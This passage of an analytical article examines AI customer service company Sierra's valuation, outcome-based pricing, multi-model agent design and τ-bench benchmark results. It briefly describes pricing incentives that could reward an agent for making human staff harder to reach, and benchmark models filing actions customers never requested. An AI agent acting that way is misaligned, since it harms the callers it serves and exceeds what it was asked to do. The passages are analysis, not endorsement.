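ARR of $4.8 billion would be twice Samsara's current figure. If Sierra had 500 customers in 2031, they would have to pay an average of $9.6 million a year each, while the average in early 2026 was probably below $1 million. But $4.8 billion is only 1.2% of the $400 billion that Taylor says the world spends on customer service each year.

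The result depends heavily on the multiple in 2031. It depends less on which ARR figure for spring 2026 is right:

| Multiple in 2031 | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $150 million | Yearly growth from $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2.4 billion | 74% | 65% |
| 10 | $4.8 billion | 100% | 89% |
| 5 | $9.6 billion | 130% | 117% |

At five times revenue, doubling revenue every year is no longer enough. A multiple of 20 would require much less growth, and buyers might pay it if Sierra were still growing very fast in 2031. But most companies slow down as they get bigger, and judging by Fin and Samsara, a large software company with more ordinary growth is valued at between five and ten times revenue. Accepting a lower return doesn't reduce the required growth much. An investor content with 15% a year would still need Sierra to be worth $31.8 billion, which at ten times revenue takes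 revenue growth of 84% a year.

Sierra will probably sell more shares before 2031 and give some to employees. Each new share reduces the percentage that the May investors own, so the company has to be worth more for them to earn the same return. If their stake shrank by a fifth, from 6.0% to 4.8%, Sierra would have to be worth $60 billion. At ten times revenue, that would require $6 billion in revenue.

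The calculation also assumes that Sierra will succeed. An investor who saw an even chance of the shares becoming worthless would want the company to be worth twice as much if it succeeded, about $96 billion. Few investors in the May round can have thought the risk was that high, and they probably had some protection against it.

### Why a headline valuation can overstate value

The protection would come from the liquidation preference attached to preferred shares. Sierra's terms are unknown, so the calculations below assume the usual kind, in which the holder gets back the original investment or their percentage of the sale price, whichever is larger.

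If a buyer paid $3.6 billion for Sierra, the price of Fin, the May investors' 6.0% share would be worth about $216 million, so they would use their preference to take their $950 million instead. That would leave $2.65 billion for the other shareholders, 22% less than the roughly $3.38 billion they would have received if all shares were treated equally.

If Sierra sold for less than $15.8 billion, the May investors would take their money back, because their 6.0% of the company would be worth less than the $950 million they put in. They are therefore buying some protection against losses as well as a share of the gains, and they will pay more for both than for the share alone.

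A simplified case shows how this can raise the valuation. Imagine that everyone expects a sale of Sierra at either $20 billion or $4 billion, with equal chances, so that the company is worth $12 billion on average:

- An ordinary 6.0% stake would bring in $1.2 billion or $240 million, an average of about $720 million.
- A preferred 6.0% stake would bring in $1.2 billion or $950 million, an average of about $1.08 billion.

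An investor could reasonably pay $950 million for the preferred stake, and newspapers would report a $15.8 billion valuation, even if everyone involved expected the company to be worth $12 billion.

In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the financial terms of each company's shares from its legal filings and used a model to value each class of shares. They then added up the classes to get a fair value for the whole company and compared it with the reported post-money valuation.

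The reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. Almost half of the companies, 65 out of 135, were worth less than $1 billion after the correction and so were not unicorns. Stanford GSB (2017) described an early version of the study, which covered 116 companies and found that all of them were overvalued.

Many of the investors had more than the standard preference. Gornall and Strebulaev found that 30% of the companies had put their newest investors ahead of all others in the order of payment. In 24%, recent investors could block a public offering priced below a certain level, and in 15% the company had guaranteed them a minimum return if it went public. Such a guarantee can matter a great deal because preferred shares usually turn into ordinary ones when a company goes public, which ends the liquidation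 preference. Taylor has said he expects Sierra to go public. If the May investors have only a standard preference, it would protect them in a low-priced sale but not in a low-priced public offering.

If Sierra's valuation were inflated by the study's average of 48%, the company would have been worth about $10.7 billion in May ($15.8 billion ÷ 1.48). This is only a rough guide, because the companies in the study raised their money years earlier and varied widely. A startup that many investors want to back can usually refuse the more unusual guarantees, so Sierra's valuation may well have been inflated by less than the average.

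### The November round

In November, Sierra announced a $1.75 billion round led by Greenoaks and Lightspeed at a $30 billion valuation, which gave the May investors some support. Sierra wrote "we're raising" and did not say whether the round had closed or whether the $30 billion included the new money. Stanciuc also described the round as still under way. Yang Liang called it complete and the valuation post-money, but the rest of that report closely follows Sierra's announcement, so both points remain uncertain.

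The May investors' gain depends somewhat on whether the $30 billion valuation includes the new money. If it does, Sierra was worth $28.25 billion before the later round, and the May shares had risen by up to 79% in less than seven months. If it doesn't, they had risen by up to 90%. Any shares that Sierra issued between the two rounds would reduce the gain. In both cases, the shares sold in the later round dilute the May investors by between 5% and 6%, which raises the valuation they need in 2031 from $48 billion to about $51 billion.

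Sierra's growth supports the May investors' valuation better than the new price does. If ARR had started at $150 million in May and doubled every year, it would have reached $400 million around October 2027, a year later than it actually did. To reach the 2031 target at ten times revenue, Sierra now has to grow by about 75% a year, which is still very fast but slower than doubling. If buyers in 2031 pay only five times revenue, ARR still has to slightly more than double every year.

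The higher valuation seems to come mostly from this growth. On Sacra's figures, the multiple was 79 in May and 75 in November, while ARR doubled. The multiple has fallen a long way since October 2024, when the $4.5 billion valuation was about 225 times the $20 million that Taylor gave for the following month.

The November price is weaker evidence, partly because existing shareholders helped to set it. A venture fund can report a higher value to its backers when a company it has invested in raises money at a higher price. The May investors, for example, can now value their $950 million purchase at about $1.7 billion, although they may not be able to sell the shares for that. However, existing shareholders also put money into the round, which they would be unlikely to do just to improve their reports. Sierra has not said how much of the $1.75 billion came from them rather than from Lightspeed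 and other new investors.

Timing may also have helped. Sierra announced the round a week after Anthropic's record stock market listing, when investors were probably unusually keen on AI companies.

The new buyers need Sierra to be worth about $92 billion in five years to earn 25% a year, before any further dilution. At ten times revenue, that would require $9.2 billion in annual revenue, or growth of 87% every year from $400 million. The May investors needed slightly faster growth, but from a much smaller base. Nearly all of the revenue the new buyers need would have to come from contracts Sierra has not yet signed.

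## Charging by outcome, and what that does to revenue and profit

Most of those contracts will probably tie Sierra's income to how often its agents succeed. Under outcome-based pricing, a customer pays for a result, such as a resolved problem, and usually pays nothing if the agent fails. This makes the product easier to sell. But Sierra bears the cost when its agents fail, and investors cannot predict its annual revenue as confidently as they could with fixed subscriptions.

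### Paying for seats, usage or results

Business software companies have traditionally charged per seat, which means a yearly fee for each employee with access, even one who never logs in. Cloud computing companies charge for usage, such as hours of computing, and some sellers of AI agents similarly charge for each conversation.

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 1,000 conversations and resolves 700 of them. The retailer pays $1,400 under either usage pricing at $1.40 per conversation or outcome pricing at $2 per resolution (both prices are invented). If the agent gets worse and resolves only 500, the bill stays at $1,400 under usage pricing but falls to $1,000 under outcome pricing.

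Outcome pricing doesn't suit all software. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) sets two conditions for it. The software must do the work largely by itself, and the vendor and customer must both be able to tell that it produced the result. A coding assistant doesn't meet the first condition, because a programmer still directs it. When a company rents a language model directly from OpenAI, nobody can trace a particular sale to a particular request, so the second condition isn't met.

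In early 2026, Taylor described Sierra's usual terms on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Sierra and the customer agree in advance on a rate for each case the agent resolves without human help. If the agent transfers the case to an employee, the customer pays nothing. Sierra takes a commission on sales the agent makes. But according to Sierra's December 2024 post *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, transfers are free "in most cases", so some contracts presumably charge for them.

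Some of Sierra's work has no clear outcome. An agent that only greets callers and directs them to the right department doesn't resolve their problems, so Sierra may charge for each conversation instead. It has not published how much of its revenue comes from these per-conversation fees.

In November 2026, Sierra named five results it charges for. Its contracts are private, so the second and third columns of this table show only how each fee might work.

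| Result | What the customer could check | What the two sides might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A problem resolved | Whether the caller gets in touch again | Callers who gave up |
| A loan originated | The lender's loan records | How much of the work employees did |
| A driver onboarded | Whether the driver starts work | Drivers who sign up but never drive |
| An insurance claim paid | The insurer's payment records | Claims that the agent rightly refused |
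| A subscriber saved | Whether the subscriber stays for a set period | Subscribers who would have stayed anyway |

### Taylor's argument, and how far competitors have copied the model

Taylor compares outcome pricing to a change in online advertising. Websites used to charge advertisers each time an ad appeared, and later charged only when somebody clicked on it. Advertisers would pay more for a click because it was closer to a sale. He argues that a company will likewise pay more for a resolved case than for a quantity of computing, and that Sierra can earn more from that company only by making the agent better. If Sierra resolves the same case with less computing, it keeps the savings.

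Taylor also thinks the model makes the seller more accountable. In Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra*, he said that when large companies buy software, the seller usually signs the contract and moves on to other customers, while consultants spend six months or a year installing it. If the project fails, each party blames the others. A seller that earns nothing until the software works has a good reason to stay and help.

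Taylor believes older software companies will struggle to copy this pricing. A company that charges per seat loses revenue when its AI agent does well, because the customer then needs fewer employees and so fewer seats. He told the Sequoia audience that changing a business model is even harder than closing a technology gap, and that many chief executives have lost their jobs because investors would not wait for the change to pay off.

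The older companies may have less to lose than this implies. In a hypothetical case, a client has 1,000 service employees and pays a software company $2,000 a year for each seat, or $2 million in total. An AI agent takes over half of the work, and the client cancels 500 seats, which costs the software company $1 million a year. If each employee used to handle 10,000 conversations a year, the agent now settles 5 million. If the client bought the agent from the software company and not from Sierra, those conversations bring in $5 million at $1 each, and the software company's annual revenue rises by $4 million overall.

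The new revenue would be less profitable, since every conversation has a computing cost, and the change would disrupt forecasts and sales commissions for a while. Several companies have accepted these obstacles. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Salesforce first charged per conversation for its agents, then sold credits, and more recently began charging per resolution for one agent. According to Stanciuc, Zendesk, which sells customer service software, is moving the same way.

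Intercom makes Fin, the agent that gave its name to the business Salesforce agreed to buy. It kept charging for seats and added a fee of $0.99 for each problem Fin resolves. Sacra's *Sierra Aligns Pricing With Automation* links this decision to slower growth as customers' support teams shrank. GTMnow's *How Intercom Built the Highest-Performing AI Agent on the Market* reports that Fin's ARR grew from $1 million to over $100 million, and that Intercom will pay customers up to $1 million if the agent misses its resolution targets. That guarantee goes further than free transfers, because Intercom may have to pay the customer as well as forgo its fee.

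Outcome pricing probably helped Sierra win its early customers, but it is unlikely to keep competitors away for long. Taylor seems to accept part of this. He told Collison that the older companies all have "a right to win" and described the competition as a race.

### What counts as a resolved problem

Sierra has no single public definition of a resolution. It agrees on the criteria with each customer beforehand, and it acknowledges that giving a quick answer and solving a technical problem that would take an employee 20 minutes are different outcomes.

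Competitors use similar terms that can mean different things. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* says the key measure at Decagon, another startup that sells service agents, is containment, which is the share of conversations the AI fully solves. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* says Zendesk used to charge per deflection, which usually means a contact that never reaches an employee.

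The difference matters most when a caller gives up. Imagine that an agent takes 1,000 calls. It solves 550 problems and transfers 300 callers to employees, and the other 150 callers hang up without getting help. At the invented price of $2, the bill depends on the definition:

- If the contract counts every call that does not reach an employee, the customer pays for 700 calls, or $1,400.
- If it counts only problems that the agent solved, the customer pays for 550, or $1,100.

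Some of the 150 will call again. If the agent solves their problem the second time, the seller can charge twice for one problem under the broader definition. A contract could prevent this by counting a call only if the same person does not call again about the same problem within, say, seven days. But this rule would still count the people who gave up, unless the customer also surveyed callers or reviewed a sample of recordings.

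Under the broader definition, the seller gains by making an employee harder to reach. It earns $2 when a caller gives up and nothing when the agent transfers the call. An agent that asked two more questions before each transfer might raise the seller's revenue without solving any more problems.

The company that hired the agent may not object, at least in the short run. Sacra estimates that it costs roughly $10 to $15 for a person to handle a case, so the company saves far more on an abandoned call than the seller earns from it. Taylor is right that outcome pricing aligns the seller with the buyer, but it does not necessarily align either of them with the caller, who is not a party to the contract.

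None of this is evidence that Sierra's agents keep callers from reaching a person. The companies that use them can write the transfer rules themselves, and Taylor says they usually judge a new agent by customer satisfaction as well as cost. They also decide whether to renew. These checks probably work best in retail, where an annoyed shopper can easily go elsewhere. They may work less well for a health insurer whose members got their cover through an employer and cannot easily switch.

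Fees for saved subscribers create a similar problem. The easiest way for an agent to keep a subscriber is to offer a discount, but that reduces the client's revenue while Sierra still collects its fee. A careful client would limit the discounts and pay only if the subscriber was still there some months later.

My AskAI cites three tests from a Stripe guide for deciding whether a seller can fairly charge for an outcome. Both sides must be able to measure it, they must agree that the seller's software caused it, and the buyer must be able to check the count without relying on the seller. My AskAI writes that most arguments over outcome pricing are ultimately about the last test. A large bank can compare Sierra's count with its own telephone and account records, but a smaller company may have to trust the bill.

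The lack of a shared definition also makes it hard to compare sellers. Sacra gives 60% to 80% as a common range for containment, while *Outcomes-Based Pricing*, an online summary of Taylor's views, gives 50% to 90%. An agent with an 80% rate under a loose definition could be worse than an agent with a 65% rate under a strict one.

### Why ARR is less certain when fees vary

With per-seat software, ARR is easy to calculate: a customer with 1,000 seats at $2,000 each adds $2 million. With outcome fees, nobody knows at the start of the year how many people will call or how many cases the agent will resolve. Sacra's *Sierra's Per-Resolved Conversation Pricing* says Sierra's revenue rises with the volume of customer contacts, the share the agent can handle, and the number of tasks it can complete. Contact volume is mostly outside Sierra's control. An airline gets more calls when many flights are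 cancelled, and a bank gets fewer after it fixes a confusing page on its website.

For example, if a customer expects a million conversations a year and the agent is expected to resolve 70% of them at $2 per resolution, Sierra counts $1.4 million in ARR. If there are only 800,000 conversations and the agent resolves 60%, the fees come to 800,000 × 0.60 × $2 = $960,000. That is 31% less than the ARR, although the customer has neither left nor negotiated a lower price.

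Whether Sierra would lose the remaining $440,000 depends on whether the contract sets a minimum that the customer must pay even if it uses less. Sierra has not published any minimums, but it bills each year in advance, which suggests that customers pay for an expected number of outcomes before they happen. If Sierra keeps the money for outcomes that never happen, its ARR is nearly as firm as subscription revenue for the length of the contract. If it refunds the money or carries it over to the next year, ARR is closer to a forecast.

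Monetizely, a pricing consultancy, advised Sierra to add a modest fixed platform fee on top of its outcome fees, presumably believing that Sierra did not already charge one. Its stated reason was to make customers' budgets more predictable, but the fee would also make Sierra's revenue more predictable.

A minimum commitment protects Sierra's revenue only until the contract comes up for renewal. A customer that paid for 700,000 resolutions and got 480,000 will probably ask for a smaller contract the next year. If the contract shrank to match, Sierra would keep the customer but lose almost a third of the revenue. Investors therefore need to know how much customers spend when they renew as well as how many renew, and Sierra has published neither figure.

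Taylor explained on Cheeky Pint why renewals matter. He described an ordinary software company's ARR as an annuity that grows with new contracts and shrinks when customers leave. Such a company can become very profitable just by hiring more slowly, because existing contracts keep bringing in revenue. But if investors doubt that the revenue will still be there in two or three years, he said, they value the company very differently. He was discussing the fall in older software companies' share prices, but the same reasoning applies to Sierra, which has had less time to show that its customers stay.

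In the same interview, Taylor said Sierra's ARR was around $165 million, so the figure Newcomer reported in May was ARR and was already about two months old.

### How the resolution rate affects profit

Outcome pricing makes Sierra's gross margin depend heavily on how well the agent works, because Sierra pays to run failed conversations but earns nothing from them. Sierra has not published its costs, so this example uses invented numbers. An agent handles one million conversations a year. The customer pays $2 for each resolution, and Sierra spends $0.60 per conversation on model use, telephony and other direct costs, whether or not the agent resolves it.

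- At a resolution rate of 70%, revenue is $1.4 million and the direct cost is $600,000. This leaves $800,000, a gross margin of 57%.
- At 50%, revenue is $1.0 million and the direct cost is still $600,000. This leaves $400,000, a gross margin of 40%.

The drop in the resolution rate from 70% to 50% reduces revenue by 29% but halves gross profit. At 30%, Sierra would just cover its direct costs. If it charged $1.40 for every conversation instead, it would keep its 57% margin at any resolution rate, though a dissatisfied customer would leave.

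The cost of models matters just as much. If models account for $0.40 of the $0.60 cost of a conversation, halving their cost would lower the total to $0.40. If the model cost doubled, perhaps because the agent needed more steps to handle harder cases, the total would rise to $1.00. The table shows the gross margin for each cost across the 50% to 90% range.

| Direct cost per conversation | 50% resolved | 70% resolved | 90% resolved |
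|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 60% | 71% | 78% |
| $0.60 | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| $1.00 | 0% | 29% | 44% |

In a real contract, failed conversations may cost more than successful ones, since an agent can try several approaches before it transfers the caller. Customers also tend to hand over easy tasks first, so the resolution rate could fall as a contract grows, unless the agent improves. Sierra can ask for a higher price for difficult cases, which would offset some of this.

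Sierra expects models to get cheaper and argues that its prices will not fall with them. An insurer gets the same benefit from a processed claim whatever the model costs, so Sierra should be able to keep the savings. This is probably true during a multi-year contract with a fixed price. Monetizely warns that in the longer run, outcome prices could fall as models get cheaper and more companies sell service agents.

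Current prices seem to support Monetizely. By Sacra's estimate, Sierra charges about $1.50 for a resolution that would cost $10 to $15 with a human employee. The benefit to the customer sets an upper limit on the price, but $1.50 is much closer to the $0.99 that Intercom charges. If competition reduced the price in the example from $2 to $1.50 while the direct cost per conversation fell from $0.60 to $0.40, the gross margin at a 70% resolution rate would rise from 57% to 62%, but gross profit would fall from $800,000 to $650,000. Sierra would need 23% more conversations to earn the same gross profit.

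### Deployment staff and Ghostwriter

The example so far leaves out the cost of the people who build the agents. Sierra's "agent engineers" and "agent product managers" work with customers to set up and improve each agent. Sierra says it also runs an 18-month programme in which new graduates do both jobs. Sierra can't easily avoid this work under outcome pricing, because it earns little until the agent resolves cases.

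Sierra had about 300 employees in November 2025, when its ARR was $100 million, or about $333,000 per employee. Taylor told Sources that Sierra might at least double its staff over the next year, mainly to expand abroad and hire for customer-facing roles. He did not say how many of the 300 worked on deployments.

Staff costs can greatly reduce Sierra's profit. If four people spend six months on the agent in the example, and each costs Sierra $250,000 a year, the work costs $500,000. At a resolution rate of 70%, that reduces the $800,000 left in the first year to $300,000, or 21% of revenue. At 50%, Sierra loses $100,000. If the customer renews twice on the same terms, the rate is 70% and the agent needs no more work, Sierra keeps $1.9 million of $4.2 million in revenue over the three years, or 45%.

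A company may include deployment staff in the direct cost of the service, or it may treat part of their work as a cost of winning the customer, which makes its gross margin look higher. If Sierra publishes a gross margin before it goes public, readers will need to know which method it used.

Ghostwriter is Sierra's main attempt to reduce this work. It drafts, tests and deploys agents, then reviews their conversations and suggests experiments to improve the results. If it halved the deployment work in the example, Sierra would keep $550,000 in the first year, or 39% of revenue instead of 21%. A large fall in model prices would help about as much.

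But Sierra has not published how many hours a deployment took before Ghostwriter or takes now. It says agents can go live "in weeks", but credits this to its own experience and the customer's knowledge of the business, so people clearly still do part of the work. Revenue per employee would help indicate whether Ghostwriter saves labour. If Sierra had doubled its staff to 600 by October 2026, ARR of $400 million would be about $667,000 per employee, twice as much as a year earlier. That increase would fit the claim, but larger contracts could also produce it.

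### What the margin means for the valuation

Taylor has described the margins he wants without giving a number. He told The Information that he was happy to have a software company's margins and not an infrastructure company's. He had told the Sequoia audience that companies that build language models would end up with low margins and very large sales, like cloud computing companies.

Established software companies often have gross margins of 70% to 80%. In the invented example, Sierra reaches that range, before paying any deployment staff, only if models get cheaper and the agent resolves at least 70% of conversations. Its real costs could be much lower than $0.60 per conversation, or higher. ZenML, which makes tools for AI developers, reports in *Building production grade customer experience agents at enterprise scale* that Sierra's agents use 10 to 15 models for each turn of a conversation.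 Some of those models may be small and cheap, so we can't work out the cost from the number of models.

Buyers of companies may not care much about margins at present. SaaStr, a site for software founders, reports that a gross margin above 30% no longer raises a company's sale price, citing data from the advisory firm Kroll. This probably reflects how much buyers are willing to pay for growth during the boom. A company still has to pay its engineers, sales staff and eventually shareholders out of gross profit, so margins should matter more once growth slows.

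The May investors' target of $4.8 billion in revenue by 2031 assumes a sale at ten times revenue. For a company with a 75% gross margin, that is about 13 times gross profit. If Sierra's margin were 40%, the same multiple of gross profit would value it at only 5.3 times revenue. To reach the same sale price, Sierra would need about $9 billion in revenue, so it would have to grow 127% a year from $150 million instead of 100%.

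## How Sierra's agents work and how reliably such agents perform

Sierra earns more from the same number of conversations when its agents succeed more often. An agent has to get several steps right before it replies to a customer's request. Most of what outsiders know about how often agents do so comes from a public test that Sierra's own researchers designed.

### A refund, step by step

For that test, Yao, Shinn and colleagues built in *τ-bench* (2024) a mock online shop with the kind of tools a retailer might give an agent. A tool is a small program that the agent can call, for example to look up an order. In one of their scenarios, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. With the checks that Sierra describes for its own product added, a simple version of her request would go roughly like this:

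1. The agent asks for her email address, or her name and postcode, and a tool returns her customer number.
2. The agent retrieves the order and the shop's policy on returns. The order must have arrived, the shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer has to confirm.
3. The agent picks the tool for returns over the tools for cancelling or exchanging an order. It fills in the order number, the item number and the card that should receive the refund.
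4. The agent reads these details back to Davis and waits for her to agree. One of Sierra's supervisor models can compare the planned action with the policy.
5. The agent calls the tool, and ordinary code changes the status of the order to "return requested".
6. The agent tells Davis that $54.04 will go back to her card. If the policy didn't cover her case, it would transfer her to an employee.

Language models carry out most of this process, but the code in the fifth step simply follows the instruction it receives. It rejects some mistakes, such as a card that isn't in the customer's profile. But if the agent enters the number of a different item from the same order, the code will refund the wrong item. Most errors therefore have to be caught before the agent calls the tool.

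Sierra relies on supervisors, which are models that check an agent's work, to catch many of its agents' mistakes. Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful* describes this as solving the problems of AI with more AI. Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year and plans the wrong action in 4% of them (all the numbers here are invented). A supervisor that catches three quarters of these mistakes reduces the wrong refunds from 40,000 to 10,000. If it also blocks 2% of the correct plans, another 19,200 customers have to wait for an employee. A stricter supervisor would stop more errors but also block more correct refunds. The supervisor may also misread an ambiguous policy in the same way as the agent and miss the resulting error.

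### The constellation of models

Sierra's *Constellation of models* explains that the company's platform combines many language models because no single model is good at every part of the job. Some are frontier models, the most capable on the market, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Where none of these is good enough, Sierra fine-tunes a model, training it further for one narrow task.

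Sierra divides an agent's behaviour into tasks and picks a model for each. It describes four kinds of demand:

| Kind of work | What the model has to be good at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple look-ups and tool calls | Speed, especially on the phone | Checking whether an item is in stock |
| Classification | Precise and consistent judgements | Spotting suspicious behaviour by a user |
| Reading long documents | Following complex rules without missing or inventing details | Applying a long returns policy |
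| Wording the reply | Tone | Answering a customer who is upset |

These demands conflict. Models that reason well often get much worse when they have to answer quickly, and models that write natural replies can do poorly with long documents. Sierra's own layer assigns each task to a model, and supervisors enforce the client's rules.

The 10 to 15 models per turn mentioned in the previous section are better understood as 10 to 15 model calls. ZenML's *Building Production-Scale Voice and Multi-Modal Customer Experience Agents* lists a couple of calls to frontier models for the main reasoning, several to classifiers, and some speculative calls, which start work the agent may not need. Speculative calls save time in a phone conversation, but Sierra pays for them even when the agent doesn't use the results. Taylor's figure of more than 20 requests for one reply may describe a harder case.

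The agent is still a single agent in that it has access to the whole conversation. LangChain's *Max Agency Podcast* contrasts this with a design in which one agent sorts requests and another carries them out. The second agent never receives the information the first one gathered.

Using many providers also helps when one of them has trouble. Sierra's *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably* distinguishes between changing the provider and changing the model. A GPT model may be available from both OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud, so Sierra can move traffic between them without changing the model. Switching models is riskier because the agent may then make different decisions.

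For each task, Sierra keeps an ordered list of models it has tested in advance, and a router moves down the list only when the preferred model is unavailable. Even then, the router does not switch if only one model has a function the task needs, or if the customer has already started to receive a reply, since the tone could change halfway through.

Sierra also avoids moving all its traffic from an overloaded provider to another, which would overload the second and send the traffic back to the first. When a provider reports that it has reached its limit, Sierra cuts that provider's request allowance to a fraction of its previous level, then raises it in small steps as requests succeed. For example, if Sierra halved an allowance of 100 requests and added one for each success, the allowance would drop to 50 and need 50 successes to recover. If capacity is still short, Sierra drops the least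 important requests first.

This design protects Sierra from an outage at one supplier and lets it adopt a better model for one task without changing the rest. Sierra says most agents improve with new models after "little more than a prompt tweak". But Sierra gives no error rate for the finished agent in these posts.

### What τ-bench measures

Yao and colleagues at Sierra published τ-bench in June 2024 to test whether an agent could get the information it needed from a customer while following a company's written rules. Earlier tests of agents usually supplied all the necessary information at the start. τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

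The shop's database has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer and follows a hidden instruction, such as the one about Mei Davis. Besides the refund above, she wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money. Her instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

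The shop's rules allow only a return or an exchange, so the agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell the customer both amounts, and then process the return. The agent can take at most 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

A program grades the agent by comparing the final state of the database with the one correct result and checking that the agent's messages contain any required information, in this case the two amounts. The agent passes only if both are right. This is fast and leaves no room for a grader's opinion, but the program doesn't check the rest of the conversation, and Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a bad conversation can pass. An agent that processed the return without waiting for Davis to confirm would break the shop's rules and still leave the database in the correct state.

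The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues reported this as under half because the average of the two rates is 48.2%. Counting every task equally would give 53%, since there are more than twice as many retail tasks. GPT-4o had a less than 25% chance of passing the same retail task in all eight attempts.

They also read through one attempt at each retail task and found 36 failures that were the agent's fault:

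- In 55% of them, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, or called the right tool with a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp in an exchange.
- In 25%, it made the wrong decision because it had misunderstood a rule. One customer wanted to exchange several items, and the agent exchanged the first one, which used up the only exchange the order allowed.
- In 19%, it dealt with only part of the request.

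In another experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the written policy. GPT-4o's retail score fell from 61.2% to 56.8%, and its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score fell further because an agent can handle most returns with common sense but can't guess an airline's baggage allowance for each class of membership. Insurance claims and mortgages probably also depend on rules an agent can't guess, and Sierra's investors hope these tasks will bring in more money.

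The retail tasks cost an average of $0.38 each in model fees, nearly all of it for rereading the policy and tool descriptions at every step. At a 61.2% success rate, that is $0.62 per solved task. Model prices and Sierra's methods have changed a great deal since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to Sierra's current costs.

### Consistency and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same requests every time or on different ones each time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits code because a programmer can test several versions and keep the one that works, while a customer service agent usually gets one chance.

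To estimate pass^k, a researcher runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This equals C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate, a method that overestimates pass^2 on average, would give 56%.

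Agents with the same average can differ greatly in consistency:

| How the agent reaches an average of 90% | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the other half | 90% | (1 + 0.8⁸) ÷ 2 = 58% |
| It always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Suppose each of these agents handles a million calls a year for a retailer, with every task equally common. Each agent would fail on 100,000 calls. The retailer can easily avoid the third agent's failures by finding the kind of request that causes them and sending those 100,000 calls to employees. With the second agent, it would have to send 500,000 calls to employees to avoid every failure. The first agent can fail on any request, so the retailer must either check every call or accept the errors.

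Pass^8 applies to eight customers with the same request, so a low score does not mean that an agent usually fails at least one of any eight customers. If eight customers call with randomly drawn requests, each of these agents has a 43% chance of succeeding with all eight.

In the original results, GPT-4o must have passed some retail tasks almost every time. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its 61.2% average would have produced a pass^8 of only 2%, but the actual figure was just under 25%. Even in 2024, a company could have given it the tasks it handled reliably, if the company could identify them in advance.

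### Scores in late 2026

Sierra has extended the test twice. In June 2025, τ²-bench added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has tools, such as the phone's settings, and the agent has to explain how to use them. In March 2026, 𝜏³-Bench added voice tests and a set of banking tasks.

The banking tasks are much harder because the agent doesn't receive the rules at the start and has to find them in 698 documents about accounts, cards and internal procedures. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a task requires an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one example, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The agent has to notice that the policies for these two requests affect each other, do things in the right order, and later refuse a claim that contradicts the rules.

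The table compares the first published results with the best recent ones. The later airline and retail scores come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which tested several recent models on the English tasks. The later banking score comes from the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent company Artificial Analysis, as it stood at the start of December.

| Tasks | First published best score | Best score in late 2026 |
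|---|---|---|
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2) |
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 88.9% (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

Sierra and others have corrected tasks and changed the simulated customer over the years, so the comparison is rough. The recent scores may also be too low. Yano and colleagues did not run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in English, but it had the best overall result among the commercial models on their Japanese version, scoring 90.7% on the airline tasks. Artificial Analysis says it stopped using the banking tasks in its main index in September, so its ranking may not include the newest models.

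The phone support tasks no longer distinguish between good models, since the two leading models both score 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom*. The banking tasks are now the most informative for an investor because they resemble the work Sierra wants to move into. Even on those tasks, the best score has doubled in about nine months.

An agent that failed on half of a bank's requests would be of little use unless the bank could predict which ones. For some of the banking results, Sierra has published pass^4, the share of tasks an agent passes in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% in all four. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, pass^4 would have been only 2%, so the results are more encouraging than the average pass rate suggests. GPT-5.5 is fairly dependable on perhaps a fifth of the tasks, and a bank could start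 with those.

Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score at launch rose from about 25% to only 40%. Some models also carried out the right actions but then added others the customer had not requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed a replacement card. A bank would have to undo these extra actions.

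All of these scores are for general language models running in simple test programs, not for Sierra's product, which adds supervisors, fine-tuned models and months of work on one client's procedures. Sierra's agents could do considerably better on a client's most common requests than the general models do on these tasks, but real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones.

### Simulated customers and real ones

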